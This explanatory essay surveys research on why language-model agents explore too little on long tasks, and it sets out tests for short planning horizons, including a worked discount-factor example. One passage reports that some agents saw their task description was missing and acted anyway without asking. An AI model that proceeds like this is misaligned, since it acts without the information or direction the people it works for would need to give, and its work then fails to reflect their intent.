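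A larger budget helps only if the model can use it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent on BrowseComp, a test of web research, regardless of its budget for summarising its earlier work. Models also differ in how long they can follow even simple instructions correctly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps of a simple task in one turn, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. An agent that gives up on a long task may have reached this limit.

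### Training that rewards finishing the task

Agents may also explore little because their training gave them no reason to explore more. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) tests what agents have learned about their surroundings and concludes that weak incentives to explore limit them more than failures of memory do. Designers usually train agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible. An agent may therefore fail a quiz about a room it didn't need to search, even though it did what it was trained to do.

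Most agents also have no steps set aside for exploring. According to *Look Before You Leap* (2026), they choose every action with the task in mind and earn rewards only for the task. The paper proposes letting the agent explore first without a goal, write a summary of what it found and then start the task. This gives the agent both reserved time to explore and more information, so an improvement would not show which of the two it had lacked.

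Giving agents more time does not ensure that they use it. *UltraHorizon* (2025) found that some agents submitted their answers too early on long exploration tasks and others too late. It therefore also ran the tasks with a fixed number of steps, which prevents agents from stopping early, though they can still waste the steps.

Some agents do not ask for information even when they need it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" and let agents either act or ask a question. In some responses, the agent acknowledged that the task was missing and acted anyway. The agents may have been continuing the pattern of actions already in the record. A short horizon does not explain this behavior well, because an agent that doesn't know its task cannot tell which action would bring a quick reward.

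### How to test for a short horizon

Researchers can lengthen an agent's horizon by training it over several attempts at the same task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) explains why this should encourage exploration. In many navigation tasks, the best strategy is to use the first attempt to find the target and the second to go straight to it.

*MAGE* (2026) uses a separate discount factor, γ_traj, for later attempts, and rewards each attempt for its improvement on the one before. With two attempts and no discounting within each, the first attempt's choices receive credit for

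R₁ + γ_traj(R₂ − R₁)

where R₁ and R₂ are the scores on the two attempts. Suppose an agent that heads straight for where it expects the target succeeds 40 percent of the time on both attempts, while one that looks around first succeeds 10 percent of the time and then 90 percent. Going straight is worth 0.4, and looking around is worth 0.1 + 0.8γ_traj, so looking around is better if γ_traj is above 0.375. At γ_traj = 1, the first score cancels out and exploring on the first attempt costs nothing.

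Researchers could train otherwise identical agents with different values of γ_traj and compare how much they explore. But agents with a high γ_traj would also get more practice at exploring, so they might become more skilled as well as more patient.

A test that involves no further training would avoid this problem. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which evaluates language models as substitutes for human participants, describes a suitable test called the horizon task. The experimenter dictates the first four choices between two options with unknown rewards, and the participant then makes either one or six free choices. An agent that values later rewards should be more willing to try the less familiar option when it has six choices left. If the number of choices makes no difference, the agent may be myopic or may not understand what the information is worth. Researchers could then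 tell it how much trying the less familiar option would add to its expected total. This should change the choice of a patient agent that only lacked the skill to work it out, but not the choice of a myopic one.
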